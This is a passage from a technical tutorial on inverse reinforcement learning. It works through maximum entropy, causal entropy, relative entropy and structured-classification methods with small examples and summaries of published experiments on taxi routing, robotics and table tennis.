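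### What the observer has to record

Apart from where each path begins and ends, the calculation uses only the average feature count from the recorded behaviour. The agent that chooses between two fixed plans and the agent that sometimes returns from B both average 1.6 visits, so both get θ_B = ln 4 and the same four predicted probabilities. But the first agent never leaves B once it is there, while the second leaves in 40% of its runs. A record of their actions would show this difference, but MaxEnt IRL with these features would not use it.

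As with Ng and Russell's trajectory algorithm, the observer therefore needs complete paths but not the agent's policy. If the features depend only on states, it doesn't need the agent's actions either. Any missing visits to B would make the estimate of θ_B too low.

The observer also needs the dynamics, because Z(θ) sums over all the paths the agent could have taken. Suppose the agent can also reach a third place, C, from anywhere in one move, and C is worth the same as A. The same 1.6 visits to B now give θ_B = ln 8 instead of ln 4, because visiting B as often despite having more alternatives indicates a stronger preference for it.

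Maximum entropy IRL can use an agent's mistakes to rank the places it likes less. In the earlier example with place C, the agent always went to B, so Ng and Russell's program couldn't rank A and C. If the agent instead lands in B on 80% of moves, in A on 15% and in C on 5%, the method infers that θ_A − θ_C = ln 3. This inference assumes that worse mistakes are rarer. If the agent picks C less often only because it doesn't know the way, the inferred reward is wrong.

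### A planning run for every gradient step

Listing all the paths is feasible only in toy problems, because even two actions give more than a billion paths over thirty moves. Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm computes the expected counts in two passes without listing the paths.

The backward pass starts at the end of the path and gives each state a weight Z(s), which is the sum of exp(reward) over all paths that continue from it:

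Z(s, a) = exp(R(s)) Σ P(s′ | s, a) Z(s′), and Z(s) = Σ Z(s, a), summed over actions.

In the example with θ_B = ln 4, the last state has a weight of 1 if it is A and 4 if it is B. (The published algorithm starts all the weights at 1, which omits the last state's reward.) With one move left, staying in A has a weight of 1 and switching to B has a weight of 4, so A's total is 5. Staying in B has a weight of 16 and switching to A has a weight of 4, so B's total is 20. With two moves left, staying in A has a weight of 5 and switching to B has a weight of 20, so A's total is 25. An action's probability is its weight divided by its state's total, so an agent starting in A switches on its first move with probability 20/25 = 0.8.

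The forward pass applies these probabilities from the starting state. The agent is in B with probability 0.8 after the first move and 0.8 after the second, so the expected number of visits is 1.6. This equals the observed count, so the gradient is zero and the search stops.

Each step of the backward pass is like a sweep of value iteration, but with a sum of exponentials instead of a maximum. It takes about as many operations as that sweep, or fewer if each action can lead to only a few states. A path of L steps needs about L sweeps. For a discounted world without a fixed end, Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in ordinary value iteration, so a γ close to 1 again means many sweeps. The forward pass is a policy evaluation of similar size. A gradient step therefore takes roughly as much computation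 as solving the forward problem once, and the next step has to repeat that computation because every Z(s) depends on θ.

In a road network, every gradient step needs a separate planning run for each destination. A trip ends at its destination, where reward stops accumulating, so trips to different places belong to slightly different MDPs, though they can share one set of weights. The Pittsburgh network had over 900,000 transitions between road segments, and planning for a route of 300 segments would take at least 300 sweeps over them, or about 270 million operations. With about 1,850 training trips to different destinations, a single gradient step would take about 500 billion operations.

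In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) trained models on taxi routes in Porto, Portugal, whose road network they represented with 292,604 segments. Each model took about eight hours to train on a 24-core workstation. In problems with continuous states, solving the MDP for each candidate reward usually takes a full run of reinforcement learning. *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a maximum-likelihood method took an average of 510 seconds per reward update, or about 170 updates a day, on CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

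The loops can also make training unstable, according to *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025). Later methods shorten or remove the inner loop, but *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) argues that even a few steps of policy improvement per reward update are still a burden.

### Predicting taxi routes

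Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They matched the records to a map of over 300,000 road segments, treating each segment as a state, and split the records into about 13,000 trips wherever a taxi had stopped for long enough. They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403.

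The reward had 22 features, which counted the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed and with each number of lanes, and the turns of each kind. The model received the start and destination of each test trip and had to predict the route:

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
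| Action-based model, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based model, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

MaxEnt IRL did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant but modest. Predicting the fastest route already matched 72% of the distance, and MaxEnt IRL beat the better of the two action-based predictions by about one percentage point. Its advantage was clearer in the probabilities it gave to routes, which were typically almost three times those of the action-based model if the logarithms are natural.

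Better features helped more than changing the model had. In Ziebart, Maas and colleagues' follow-up, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, the share of distance matched rose to 82.6% when the features included the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion. Models that predicted each turn from the goal or the last few road segments, without planning, matched about 62%. Since MaxEnt IRL gives every path a probability, it can also estimate where a driver is heading from the first part of a route.

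Even in this demonstration, Ziebart and colleagues saved time by training on a smaller fixed set of reasonably good paths instead of summing over every path. This also limited the role of cycles, which can make Z(θ) infinite when paths have no maximum length. For example, if each junction offers two ways onward, the number of paths doubles at every step, and Z(θ) is infinite unless the reward for each step is below −ln 2, or about −0.69.

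Snoswell and colleagues' results from Porto suggest that the shortcut may have mattered. They found that the algorithm as published in 2008 matched far less of the drivers' routes than a rule that always chose the shortest path. Their own exact version did better than both. A likely reason is that the published algorithm assumes paths of equal length, while the Porto routes ranged from a few segments to 400.

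In the taxi study, the observer only watched the drivers, without asking what they would do elsewhere or giving them experimental routes to drive. This worked because the other information the method needed was easy to get. A road map supplied the dynamics, since a turn reliably leads to the next road, and a database supplied the features. The drivers knew their destination in advance, and the observer could learn it once the trip had ended. An observer of an animal in a forest or a trader in a market would have no such map.

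### Comparing whole paths or single actions

The action-based model in the table is the usual alternative to MaxEnt IRL for modeling an agent that makes mistakes. It gives an action a probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)), where Q* is the reward for taking that action and then following the best path. Ziebart and colleagues argue that this model introduces a distortion called label bias.

"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" illustrates the difference between action-based models and MaxEnt IRL with three routes that connect the same two points and earn the same reward. At the start, the driver can take the road for route 3 or a road that later divides into routes 1 and 2. In the action-based model, each road has a probability of 50% because both lead to equally good routes. Routes 1 and 2 split the 50% for their shared road, so each gets 25%. MaxEnt IRL compares complete routes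 and gives each a probability of one third. In its backward pass, the road that divides has twice the weight of the other because it leads to two routes.

Label bias can make a worse route the most likely one. If routes 1 and 2 each have a reward 0.5 higher than route 3, the action-based model gives them a probability of 31% each and route 3 38%, while MaxEnt IRL gives them 38% each and route 3 23%. The action-based model's training problem is also not convex, so a solver may get stuck at weights that are only locally best.

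Complete routes may not always be the right thing to compare. If routes 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small square they use, a driver may think of them as one option, and then the better prediction is 25% for each of them and 50% for route 3. MaxEnt IRL would give the road they share more weight because the map shows both sides of the square. The right comparison depends on how the agent thinks about its options, which the map doesn't show.

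The two models performed almost equally well in later tests. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compared them on car trips in several metropolitan areas, counting a prediction as correct only if it matched the whole route. With linear rewards, MaxEnt IRL and the action-based model each predicted 45.2% of routes correctly, against 42.4% for maximum margin planning and 40.3% for the fastest route. With neural networks added to the reward, MaxEnt IRL was slightly ahead for cars and slightly behind for two-wheelers. Comparing every method on the worldwide network of 200 million states required too much computation, so the researchers trained only a hybrid there. It sums over paths for a limited number of steps, then switches to a planner that needs less computation and finds the single best route.

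### Actions with uncertain outcomes

The formula P(path) ∝ exp(θ·f) is exact only if the result of each action is certain. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) multiply exp(θ·f) by the probabilities of the transitions along the path. They describe this as an approximation that assumes randomness has a limited effect on behaviour.

When luck has a large effect, the formula treats it as something the agent can choose. Gleave and Toyer give an example in which the agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a safe route or try a shortcut, which leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a state worth −100. Without discounting, the safe route has a weight of e, the lucky shortcut has e/2, and the unlucky shortcut has practically none. The formula thus gives the agent a one-third chance of taking the shortcut and almost no chance of an unlucky result. A real agent can't control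 where the shortcut leads, so a sensible one would avoid it.

The published algorithm doesn't follow this formula exactly. Its forward pass uses the true odds of each outcome, so its expected counts include unlucky shortcuts that the formula practically rules out. Snoswell and colleagues prove that the two disagree and give an algorithm that follows the formula exactly. They tested both algorithms with 50 demonstrations on FrozenLake, a 16-state grid on which the agent often slips. The value an agent would lose by planning with the inferred reward, summed over all states, was 55 with the exact algorithm and 634 with the published one. This doesn't show that the formula is sound, because the exact algorithm keeps the formula's faulty treatment of luck.

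Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, repair the formula itself. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty of each action given only what the agent has seen by that time. Maximising it, while still matching the feature counts, leads to

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), and P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

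The earlier backward pass averaged the exponentials of future values, so a good outcome could outweigh a terrible one. The new version averages the values themselves. In the shortcut example, Q is 1 for the safe route and −49.5 for the shortcut, so the probability of taking the shortcut is around 10^−22. When every action has only one possible outcome, the two versions give the same probabilities.

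Ziebart and colleagues tested the fix in a helicopter simulator. They generated five flights of 100 steps by adding noise to the actions of a controller that hovers optimally, then inferred a cost function from these flights and built a new controller for it. Under the true cost function, the new controller did at least as well as the noisy flights and often better. A controller built with maximum margin planning did poorly, because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal.

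The repaired method needs the same inputs and inner loop as before. Replacing log Σ exp with a maximum turns its equations into those of ordinary value iteration. Economists arrived at an equivalent model in a different way, as Kang proves, and Rust's 1987 algorithm for estimating it also solves the agent's planning problem inside the search for its reward. In the economists' version, the agent always takes the best action, but its reward at each step includes a random amount that the observer can't see. An observer who has only records of states, actions and next states can't tell an agent that makes mistakes from one that knows something the observer doesn't.

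## Relative entropy IRL, which replaces the planner with sampled trajectories

Maximum entropy IRL needs the dynamics because it sums over every path the agent could have taken. Relative entropy IRL (RelEnt IRL) estimates that sum from a sample of paths, so the observer needs neither the transition probabilities nor a planner. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed the method with robots in mind, whose states are continuous and whose dynamics are often hard to write down. They point out that earlier methods can also do without known dynamics by running a reinforcement learning algorithm whenever they need a best policy, but each run takes many steps of new experience. RelEnt IRL can reuse one set of sampled paths throughout. The observer still has to obtain that sample, and a poor one can make the inferred reward meaningless.

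### Staying close to a baseline

The method starts from a baseline policy, which can be as simple as choosing actions at random. An agent that follows the baseline produces each path τ with some probability Q(τ). RelEnt IRL looks for the distribution P over paths that differs least from Q while roughly matching the observed agent's feature counts. Relative entropy, also called KL divergence, measures the difference:

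Σ P(τ) ln( P(τ) / Q(τ) ).

It is zero when P equals Q, and it grows as P gives more probability to paths that the baseline seldom takes. The constraints are that the probabilities add up to 1 and that, for every feature i, the expected count under P lies within a tolerance ε_i of the observed average f̃_i. The same calculation as in MaxEnt IRL, with ln( P(τ) / Q(τ) ) in place of log P, gives

P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θ·f) / Z(θ),

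where Z(θ) is now the sum of Q(τ) exp(θ·f) over all paths. Snoswell and colleagues show that, when all paths have the same length, MaxEnt IRL is the special case with a uniform baseline, meaning one that picks every action with equal probability.

The learned weights depend on the baseline. In the two-move example, the agent visits B 1.6 times on average. A uniform baseline gives θ_B = ln 4, or about 1.39, as before. A baseline that goes to B on 80% of its moves matches the agent without any adjustment, so θ_B is 0. If the baseline goes to B on 90% of its moves, θ_B is about −0.81, and a planner that maximised this reward would stay in A. The weights describe how the agent differs from the baseline, so an observer can't interpret them without knowing what the baseline does.

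Boularias and colleagues set the tolerance with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of n samples is likely to be from the true value. The tolerance shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations. In the search for θ, it acts as a penalty on the size of the weights, which keeps them finite for an agent that always goes to B. It can also hide a real preference. For a count between 0 and 2, ten demonstrations give a tolerance of 0.77 visits at 95% confidence. The uniform baseline's average of one visit is within that tolerance of 1.6, so the method returns a reward of zero. The method needs about 17 demonstrations to give B any positive weight, and 1,000 to raise θ_B to 1.16.

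### How the dynamics cancel

As in MaxEnt IRL, the observer finds the weights by following a gradient. For a feature with a positive weight, the gradient is

f̃_i − Σ P(τ) f_i(τ) − ε_i.

The sum covers all possible paths, and P(τ) depends on the unknown dynamics. Importance sampling estimates such a sum from paths drawn from a different distribution, giving more weight to paths that are less likely under that distribution than under P.

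Suppose the observer collects paths by following a sampling policy π. The probability of a path has two parts. One is D(τ), the probability of the starting state multiplied by all the transition probabilities along the path. The other is the product of the action probabilities, which is U(τ) for the baseline and π(τ) for the sampling policy. Leaving out Z(θ), the weight of a sampled path is its probability under P divided by its probability under the sampling policy:

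w(τ) = D(τ) U(τ) exp(θ·f) / ( D(τ) π(τ) ) = ( U(τ) / π(τ) ) exp(θ·f).

D(τ) cancels, so the observer never needs the transition probabilities. Z(θ) is also unknown, but it is the same for every path, and dividing by the total weight removes it. The estimated gradient is

f̃_i − Σ w(τ) f_i(τ) / Σ w(τ) − ε_i,

with both sums over the sampled paths only.

The dynamics still affect the result through the sampled paths. If a car skids on one turn in ten, about a tenth of the sampled turns will include a skid. A gradient step only reweights paths that the observer already has. With 1,000 paths and 290 features, that takes a few hundred thousand multiplications, however many states the world has.

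In the two-place world, suppose the observer runs a uniform policy 100 times and gets A, A, A 28 times; A, A, B 24 times; A, B, A 26 times; and A, B, B 22 times. The uniform policy is both the baseline and the sampling policy, so U(τ)/π(τ) is 1. If x = exp(θ_B), the estimated number of visits to B is (50x + 44x²)/(28 + 50x + 22x²). If we ignore the tolerance, this must equal 1.6, so x is about 4.53 and θ_B is about 1.51 instead of 1.39. The error comes from a slight shortage of A, B, B in the sample.

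Relative entropy IRL still has MaxEnt IRL's flaw of modeling chance outcomes as if the agent could choose them, because sampling trajectories doesn't change the form of P(τ).

### The second set of trajectories

RelEnt IRL requires known features and complete demonstrations of equal length. In *Model-Free IRL Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Jain, Doshi and Banerjee had to lengthen their shorter records to use the method. They repeated the last state and action in a grid world, and assumed that cars on a freeway kept a constant speed after the last frame. This padding adds to the feature counts, so it can change the inferred reward.

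The new requirement is the second set of trajectories, which must come from the same environment and starting conditions as the demonstrations. An observer can produce them by acting in the environment or running a simulator, or may find suitable records of other agents' behavior.

In RelEnt IRL, the observer can choose the baseline policy and doesn't have to discover it from the agent. Boularias and colleagues also allow the sampling policy to be arbitrary, and use a uniform one on the racetrack. Anyone who generates the sample knows its action probabilities, and an observer who uses the sampling policy as the baseline doesn't need them, because U(τ)/π(τ) is then 1 for every path. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) object in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* that baseline policies are generally unknown, and that RelEnt IRL can't be applied when they are. That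 isn't a problem for either of these observers, but it is for one who has only other people's records and wants a particular baseline, such as the uniform one, because that observer would have to estimate how likely those people were to act as they did.

Muelling, Boularias and colleagues (2014) used only recorded play in *Learning Strategies in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They used motion capture to record seven people, each playing the same skilled opponent. The demonstrations were the competitive rallies of the only player who beat that opponent. The second set of trajectories combined the other players' games with the winner's cooperative game. The formula doesn't divide by anyone's action probabilities, so the pooled play in the second set is in effect the baseline.

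Under the inferred reward, the winner scored higher than every other player, including players whose rallies the researchers had left out when fitting it. But one novice scored closer to the winner than the only other skilled player in the group did. The dynamics term D(τ) also cancels only approximately. The opponent is part of each player's environment, and in two of the three playing conditions the opponent had instructions to cooperate or to return the ball nicely, so D(τ) differed between the demonstrations and much of the second set.

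The second set also contains information that the demonstrations lack. In Jain and colleagues' grid world, the agent avoided blue cells. RelEnt IRL gave blue a negative weight because the random paths in its second set crossed blue cells and the demonstrations didn't. Jain and colleagues' own methods, which use only the demonstrations, gave blue a weight near zero. When moves sometimes slipped sideways, so the agent occasionally landed on blue by accident, these methods gave blue a clearly positive weight.

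For the freeway experiment, Jain and colleagues picked 12 drivers who accelerated often and drew the second set at random from all 260 recorded drivers. RelEnt IRL inferred a strong preference for getting ahead of trucks and almost no interest in safety or travel time. The other methods found much less evidence of an interest in trucks. RelEnt IRL may have picked up what set these 12 apart from ordinary drivers, which is not necessarily what mattered most to them.

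### Paths that the sample leaves out

Importance sampling can reweight sampled paths, but it can't add missing ones. Suppose the observer in the two-place world has sampled the paths A, A, A; A, A, B; and A, B, A, but never A, B, B. No sampled path visits B more than once, so the estimated count stays below 1 for every θ_B, while the observed average is 1.6. The gradient therefore never reaches zero, and θ_B grows without limit unless the tolerance is at least 0.6. Ten uniform samples miss A, B, B about 6% of the time, and twenty miss it about 0.3% of the time.

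Longer paths make this much worse. Over 40 moves, a uniform policy produces the path of the consistent agent, which goes to B and stays there, with probability 2^−40, or about once in 1.1 trillion runs. A simulator that generated a million paths a second would need about 13 days to produce that path once, and about 36,000 years to produce the 60-move version.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under conditions that often hold in large systems, the number of samples needed is roughly e raised to the relative entropy between the target distribution and the sampling distribution. When the observer samples from the baseline, RelEnt IRL minimises this same relative entropy, so the method needs more samples the less the agent behaves like the baseline. With a random sampler, it therefore needs the most samples for a consistent agent.

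For an agent that picks B on 80% of its 40 moves, the rule gives about 2,200 uniform samples, while the usual calculation, based on the variance, gives about 220,000. But the rule is only a rough guide at this length. The agent visits B 32 times on average, and only about one uniform path in 11,000 visits B that often or more. A sample of 2,200 would usually contain no such path, so no finite weight would fit. Adding samples also helps only slowly. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) restates the theorem for rare events and finds that the leading part of the error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes sixteen times as many samples.

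The observer may not notice that a sample is too small. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that a common check, the spread of the sampled weights, is an unreliable way to detect this. If the sample lacks A, B, B, the observer can't tell from the sample that an important path is missing.

### The original experiments

Boularias and colleagues tested RelEnt IRL on three tasks. The first was a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, each a combination of position and velocity. Changes of speed succeeded 90% of the time at low speed and 20% at high speed. The true reward was 5 for finishing and −1 for leaving the track, and the methods had to infer the weights of three features from ten demonstrations of 40 steps. RelEnt IRL used uniformly sampled paths, and MaxEnt IRL used dynamics estimated from such paths. Both recovered rewards that led to nearly optimal driving, but the researchers made the task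 easier for MaxEnt IRL by giving it the list of possible next states, so that it had to estimate only the success probabilities. A version of maximum margin planning that relearned a policy for every candidate reward did poorly with the same number of samples.

The second task was a 50 by 50 grid with a reward of 1 in one corner and penalties of −1 scattered over about a third of the other cells. Moves failed 30% of the time, and each run began in a random cell. With ten demonstrations of 100 steps, MaxEnt IRL with learned dynamics failed to find the reward at the goal, and its policy earned zero on average. RelEnt IRL recovered a reward similar to the true one from only ten sampled paths.

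Ten walks is surprisingly few, because a random walk of 100 steps visits on average fewer than 50 of the 2,500 cells, so ten will rarely reach the goal. They were probably enough because the poor coverage did little harm here. If the demonstrations reach the goal and the samples never do, the weight on a feature that marks the goal keeps rising, which gives it the right sign but an arbitrary size. Each reward was judged by the best policy for it, and the right sign may be enough to produce a good policy.

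They found these best policies with the true dynamics, so that errors in planning wouldn't affect the comparison. Someone who wanted to predict behaviour from the inferred reward would still have to solve the forward problem once. The grid result also doesn't show that sampling is better than planning when the dynamics are known, since MaxEnt IRL failed there with a poor model of the dynamics.

The third task was ball-in-a-cup, a toy in which the player swings a ball on a string and catches it in a cup. Ten recorded human movements served as demonstrations. The 29 features, including one for the ball being in the cup, were each repeated over ten overlapping time windows, which made 290 in total. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, the inferred reward led to a policy that caught the ball every time in all three runs. The search for that policy started from seven other human movements, which the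 researchers had altered slightly so that the ball just missed the cup.

Boularias and colleagues left MaxEnt IRL out of this test because no model could describe the toy's dynamics accurately. They did have a simulator of the toy, and had filtered the recordings to agree with it. RelEnt IRL let them use the simulator without writing down its transition probabilities, but an observer with neither a simulator nor the toy could not have repeated the experiment.

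Later tests by other researchers were less favourable. In *Density Matching Reward Learning*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2016) inferred rewards for three styles of simulated driving from 30 demonstrations each. Cars using RelEnt IRL's rewards crashed in 57% of runs in the safe style, 60% in the fast style and 48% when tailgating. The crash rates for MaxEnt IRL, with positions and speeds divided into coarse steps, were 20%, 40% and 13%. Neither method was clearly better on an unfamiliar track. Choi and colleagues were presenting their own method, which didn't crash on the roads used for the demonstrations.

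### Guided cost learning

The best sampling policy would produce paths in proportion to exp(θ·f) for the right θ. In the two-move example, that policy goes to B with probability 0.8 on each move. The path A, B, B then makes up 64% of the sample instead of 25%, and with a uniform baseline all the weights are equal. But this policy follows from the correct reward, which the observer doesn't know yet.

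Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, approach the ideal sampler step by step. Their algorithm infers a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed, and repeats four operations:

1. Run the current controller, which starts out either random or fitted to the demonstrations, and add its trajectories to the sample.
2. Use all the trajectories so far, with importance weights, to update the cost.
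3. Fit simple local models of the dynamics to the newest trajectories.
4. Use those models to improve the controller a little under the new cost, then return to the first step.

This brings policy optimisation back, but with less computation than the inner loop of the older methods. The algorithm improves the policy by one limited step for each candidate cost, rather than finding the best policy, and learns the cost and the policy together.

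Finn and colleagues also ran into the coverage problem. When they estimated the gradient from small batches of samples, the weights often grew without limit. They fixed this by adding demonstrations to each batch, which in the two-place world would put A, B, B back into the sample. Computing the importance weights then requires the probability of each demonstration, which is unknown, so the team approximated it by fitting a bell-shaped distribution to the demonstrations.

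"Guided Cost Learning" compared its method with RelEnt IRL on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, using 25 to 30 demonstrations that people gave by moving the robot's arm. Both methods used a neural network for the cost and started from a controller fitted to the demonstrations. RelEnt IRL never succeeded at placing a dish in a rack after 100 samples, while guided cost learning always succeeded after 90. When pouring almonds from one cup into another, RelEnt IRL succeeded 10% of the time and guided cost learning 84.7%. In simulation, giving RelEnt IRL more samples generally didn't help, because they all came from the same distribution.

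The 84.7% is the success rate of the controller that the algorithm trained along with the cost. When Finn and colleagues kept the cost and trained a new controller from scratch, pouring succeeded only 34% of the time. They say that costs learned for complex skills tend to explain the demonstrations only locally, and that a user can keep the policy and discard the cost. That suits someone who wants a robot to pour almonds, but not an observer who wants to know the agent's reward, because the cost is the estimate of that reward.

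Guided cost learning also requires more of the observer than RelEnt IRL does. The observer can't use old records as the sample, because the algorithm has to try out each new controller. The robot could do this with the same arm that had given the demonstrations, but someone watching an animal or a stranger has no equivalent body on which to test controllers.

Most later work has kept the adaptive sampler. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) builds on adversarial IRL, which trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from a policy's, and trains the policy to make the two harder to distinguish. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) explains that training this policy amounts to improving a sampled estimate of Z(θ).

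Sampling methods of this kind are called "model-free", but they usually assume that the observer can obtain new experience on demand. Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* that their algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to find a reward for which the agent's behaviour is within ε of the best. It needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples to get a policy within ε of the agent's own. Both results require a generative model, a simulator that returns a next state for any state and action the algorithm chooses.

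New experience is easy to obtain from a language model, which can generate as much text as its user can pay for. *rePIRL* (2026) infers a reward for reasoning from example solutions. It samples from a policy trained alongside the reward instead of solving for the best policy under each reward, and uses importance weights to correct for the difference. Training a language model this way can make its output degenerate, so the policy's objective includes a bonus for varied choices.

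## Structured classification IRL, which replaces the planner with a classifier

Relative entropy IRL avoids planning, but it needs a second set of trajectories that an observer who can only watch may be unable to get. Structured classification-based IRL (SCIRL) can run on the observed agent's behaviour alone. Klein, Geist and colleagues (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, start from the idea that a classifier trained to predict the agent's actions will also yield a reward, provided it has the right inputs. Finding the reward then takes one policy evaluation and one round of supervised learning. If the observer has only the agent's own behaviour, though, the method relies on a crude guess about what would have happened had the agent acted differently.

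### A classifier whose weights are a reward

One way to clone behaviour is to train a classifier that scores each action as w·ψ(s, a) and predicts the action with the highest score. Here ψ(s, a) is a list of numbers describing the state and action, and w is a list of learned weights. These weights usually have no meaning outside the classifier.

An optimal agent also takes the action with the highest score, where the score is the action value Q(s, a). If the reward is linear in known features, then under the agent's policy

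Q(s, a) = θ·μ(s, a),

where μ(s, a) is the feature expectation of taking action a in state s and following the agent's policy from then on. SCIRL uses μ(s, a) as the classifier's input. Weights that correctly predict the agent's actions are then also the weights of a reward that makes those actions the most valuable ones.

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Estimate μ(s, a) for each recorded state and every action available there.
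2. Train a linear classifier to predict the agent's recorded actions from μ(s, a).
3. Take the classifier's weights as θ, so that the reward is R(s) = θ·φ(s).

In the two-place world, where the agent switches in A and stays in B, the exact feature expectations for γ = 0.9 are:

| State and action | Discounted visits to A | Discounted visits to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, switch (the agent's action) | 1 | 9 |
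| A, stay | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| B, stay (the agent's action) | 0 | 10 |
| B, switch | 0.9 | 9.1 |

In both places, the agent's action scores higher than the alternative by 0.9(θ_B − θ_A), so the classifier predicts both actions correctly exactly when θ_B is greater than θ_A. This is almost Ng and Russell's condition, because θ·μ(s, a) is the value of action a in state s. But SCIRL applies the condition only in the recorded states, and it penalizes violations instead of forbidding them, so a few mistakes by the agent don't force the reward to zero.

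A reward of zero gives all actions the same score, so the classifier can only choose at random. It would then be wrong half the time with two actions and 80% of the time with five. Training reduces this error, so it moves the reward away from zero.

### The large-margin loss

Any classifier with linear scores will do. Klein and colleagues minimise

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ [ max_a ( θ·μ(s_i, a) + L(s_i, a) ) − θ·μ(s_i, a_i) ] + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

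where the sum covers the N recorded pairs of a state s_i and an action a_i. The margin L is 0 for the agent's action and 1 for any other. The bracket is therefore zero if the agent's action beats every alternative by at least 1, and otherwise equals the largest shortfall. The last term penalises large weights.

Maximum margin planning has a loss of the same form, but it compares whole paths, so it needs a planner to find the best one. SCIRL compares only the few actions available in one state. With 400 recorded transitions, five actions and 729 features, computing all the scores once takes about 1.5 million multiplications, regardless of how many states the world has.

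Klein and colleagues minimise the loss by gradient descent. Starting from zero in the two-place world, each step raises θ_B and lowers θ_A by the same amount until the difference in scores, 0.9(θ_B − θ_A), reaches the margin of 1. The margin sets the size of the resulting rewards, which are (θ_A, θ_B) = (−0.56, 0.56) with a light penalty on the weights.

### How much the theorem guarantees

Klein and colleagues prove that the agent's policy is close to optimal for the inferred reward if the classifier makes few errors and the estimate of μ is good. Their Theorem 1 says that

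0 ≤ E[ V*(s) − V^E(s) ] ≤ C/(1 − γ) × ( ε_Q + 2γ ε_c R_max/(1 − γ) ).

V* is the value of the best policy under the inferred reward, and V^E is the value of the agent's policy under the same reward. The average is over the states the agent occupies in the long run. The other terms are:

- ε_c is the classification error, or the share of those states in which the classifier predicts the wrong action.
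- ε_Q measures how far errors in μ distort the comparison between actions. In each state, it takes the largest error in any action's score minus the smallest, then averages over states. An error that affects every action's score equally does no harm.
- R_max is the largest absolute value of the inferred reward.
- C is the concentration coefficient. It measures how much more often some other policy could visit a state than the agent does, and is at least 1.

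The proof first bounds how much the agent could gain by departing from its policy for one step. Part of this gain is the difference in value between the best action and the classifier's choice, which ε_Q limits because the classifier takes the best action according to its own estimates. The rest is the difference in value between the classifier's choice and the agent's, which is zero where the two match and at most 2γR_max/(1 − γ) elsewhere. Gains from later steps can add up, which accounts for the other factor of 1/(1 − γ). The bound also includes C because the best policy may lead to states that the agent rarely visits.

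The bound can be very loose. Suppose γ is 0.9, the classifier is wrong in 5% of states, μ is exact, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and C is 1, the most favourable case. The bound is then 10 × 0.05 × 1.8/0.1 = 9. Values lie between −10 and 10, so the values of two policies can differ by at most 20. If the classifier's error is above about 11%, the bound exceeds 20 and gives no information. With γ = 0.99, this happens at an error of about 1%.

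In the two-place world, the theorem gives no bound. In the long run, the agent spends all its time in B, but another policy could go to A, so the ratio of visits to A is infinite, which makes C infinite too.

The theorem also doesn't directly involve the agent's true reward. If the true rewards for A and B are 0 and 1 but the inferred rewards are equal, the left-hand side is zero, yet a planner using the inferred rewards might stay in A forever and earn no true reward. A corollary rules this out when μ is exact and the classifier makes no errors, because the agent's policy is then the only optimal one for the inferred reward.

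### Estimating the feature expectation

Each component of μ(s, a) is an action value, the one the agent's policy would have if a single feature were the reward. Any method of policy evaluation can therefore estimate it. Klein and colleagues describe several, which need very different data:

| Method | What the observer needs |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | The dynamics and the agent's policy in every state |
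| LSTD-μ | Recorded transitions, some with actions the agent would not choose, and the agent's action in each resulting state |
| Rollouts | A simulator and the ability to run the agent from chosen states |
| Agent's data and a heuristic | Transitions or runs of the agent only |

The exact calculation takes one matrix inversion, as in Ng and Russell's table-based program, and needs the same inputs.

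Klein, Geist and Pietquin introduced LSTD-μ in *Batch, Off-policy and Model-free Apprenticeship Learning* (2011). It relies on the fact that, on average,

μ(s, a) = φ(s) + γμ(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is what the agent does there. LSTD-μ approximates μ by a weighted sum of chosen functions of the state and action. It then solves one set of linear equations for the weights that make the two sides agree as nearly as those functions allow. A single matrix inversion serves all the features.

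The recorded actions need not be the agent's, but the observer needs data on what happens after actions the agent wouldn't choose. Klein and colleagues suggest collecting this data from an agent that usually follows its policy and occasionally acts at random. The observer also needs to know what the agent would do in the resulting state s′. It can find out by nudging the agent and watching how it recovers. If the observer can't interfere, it has to wait for the agent to make a mistake.

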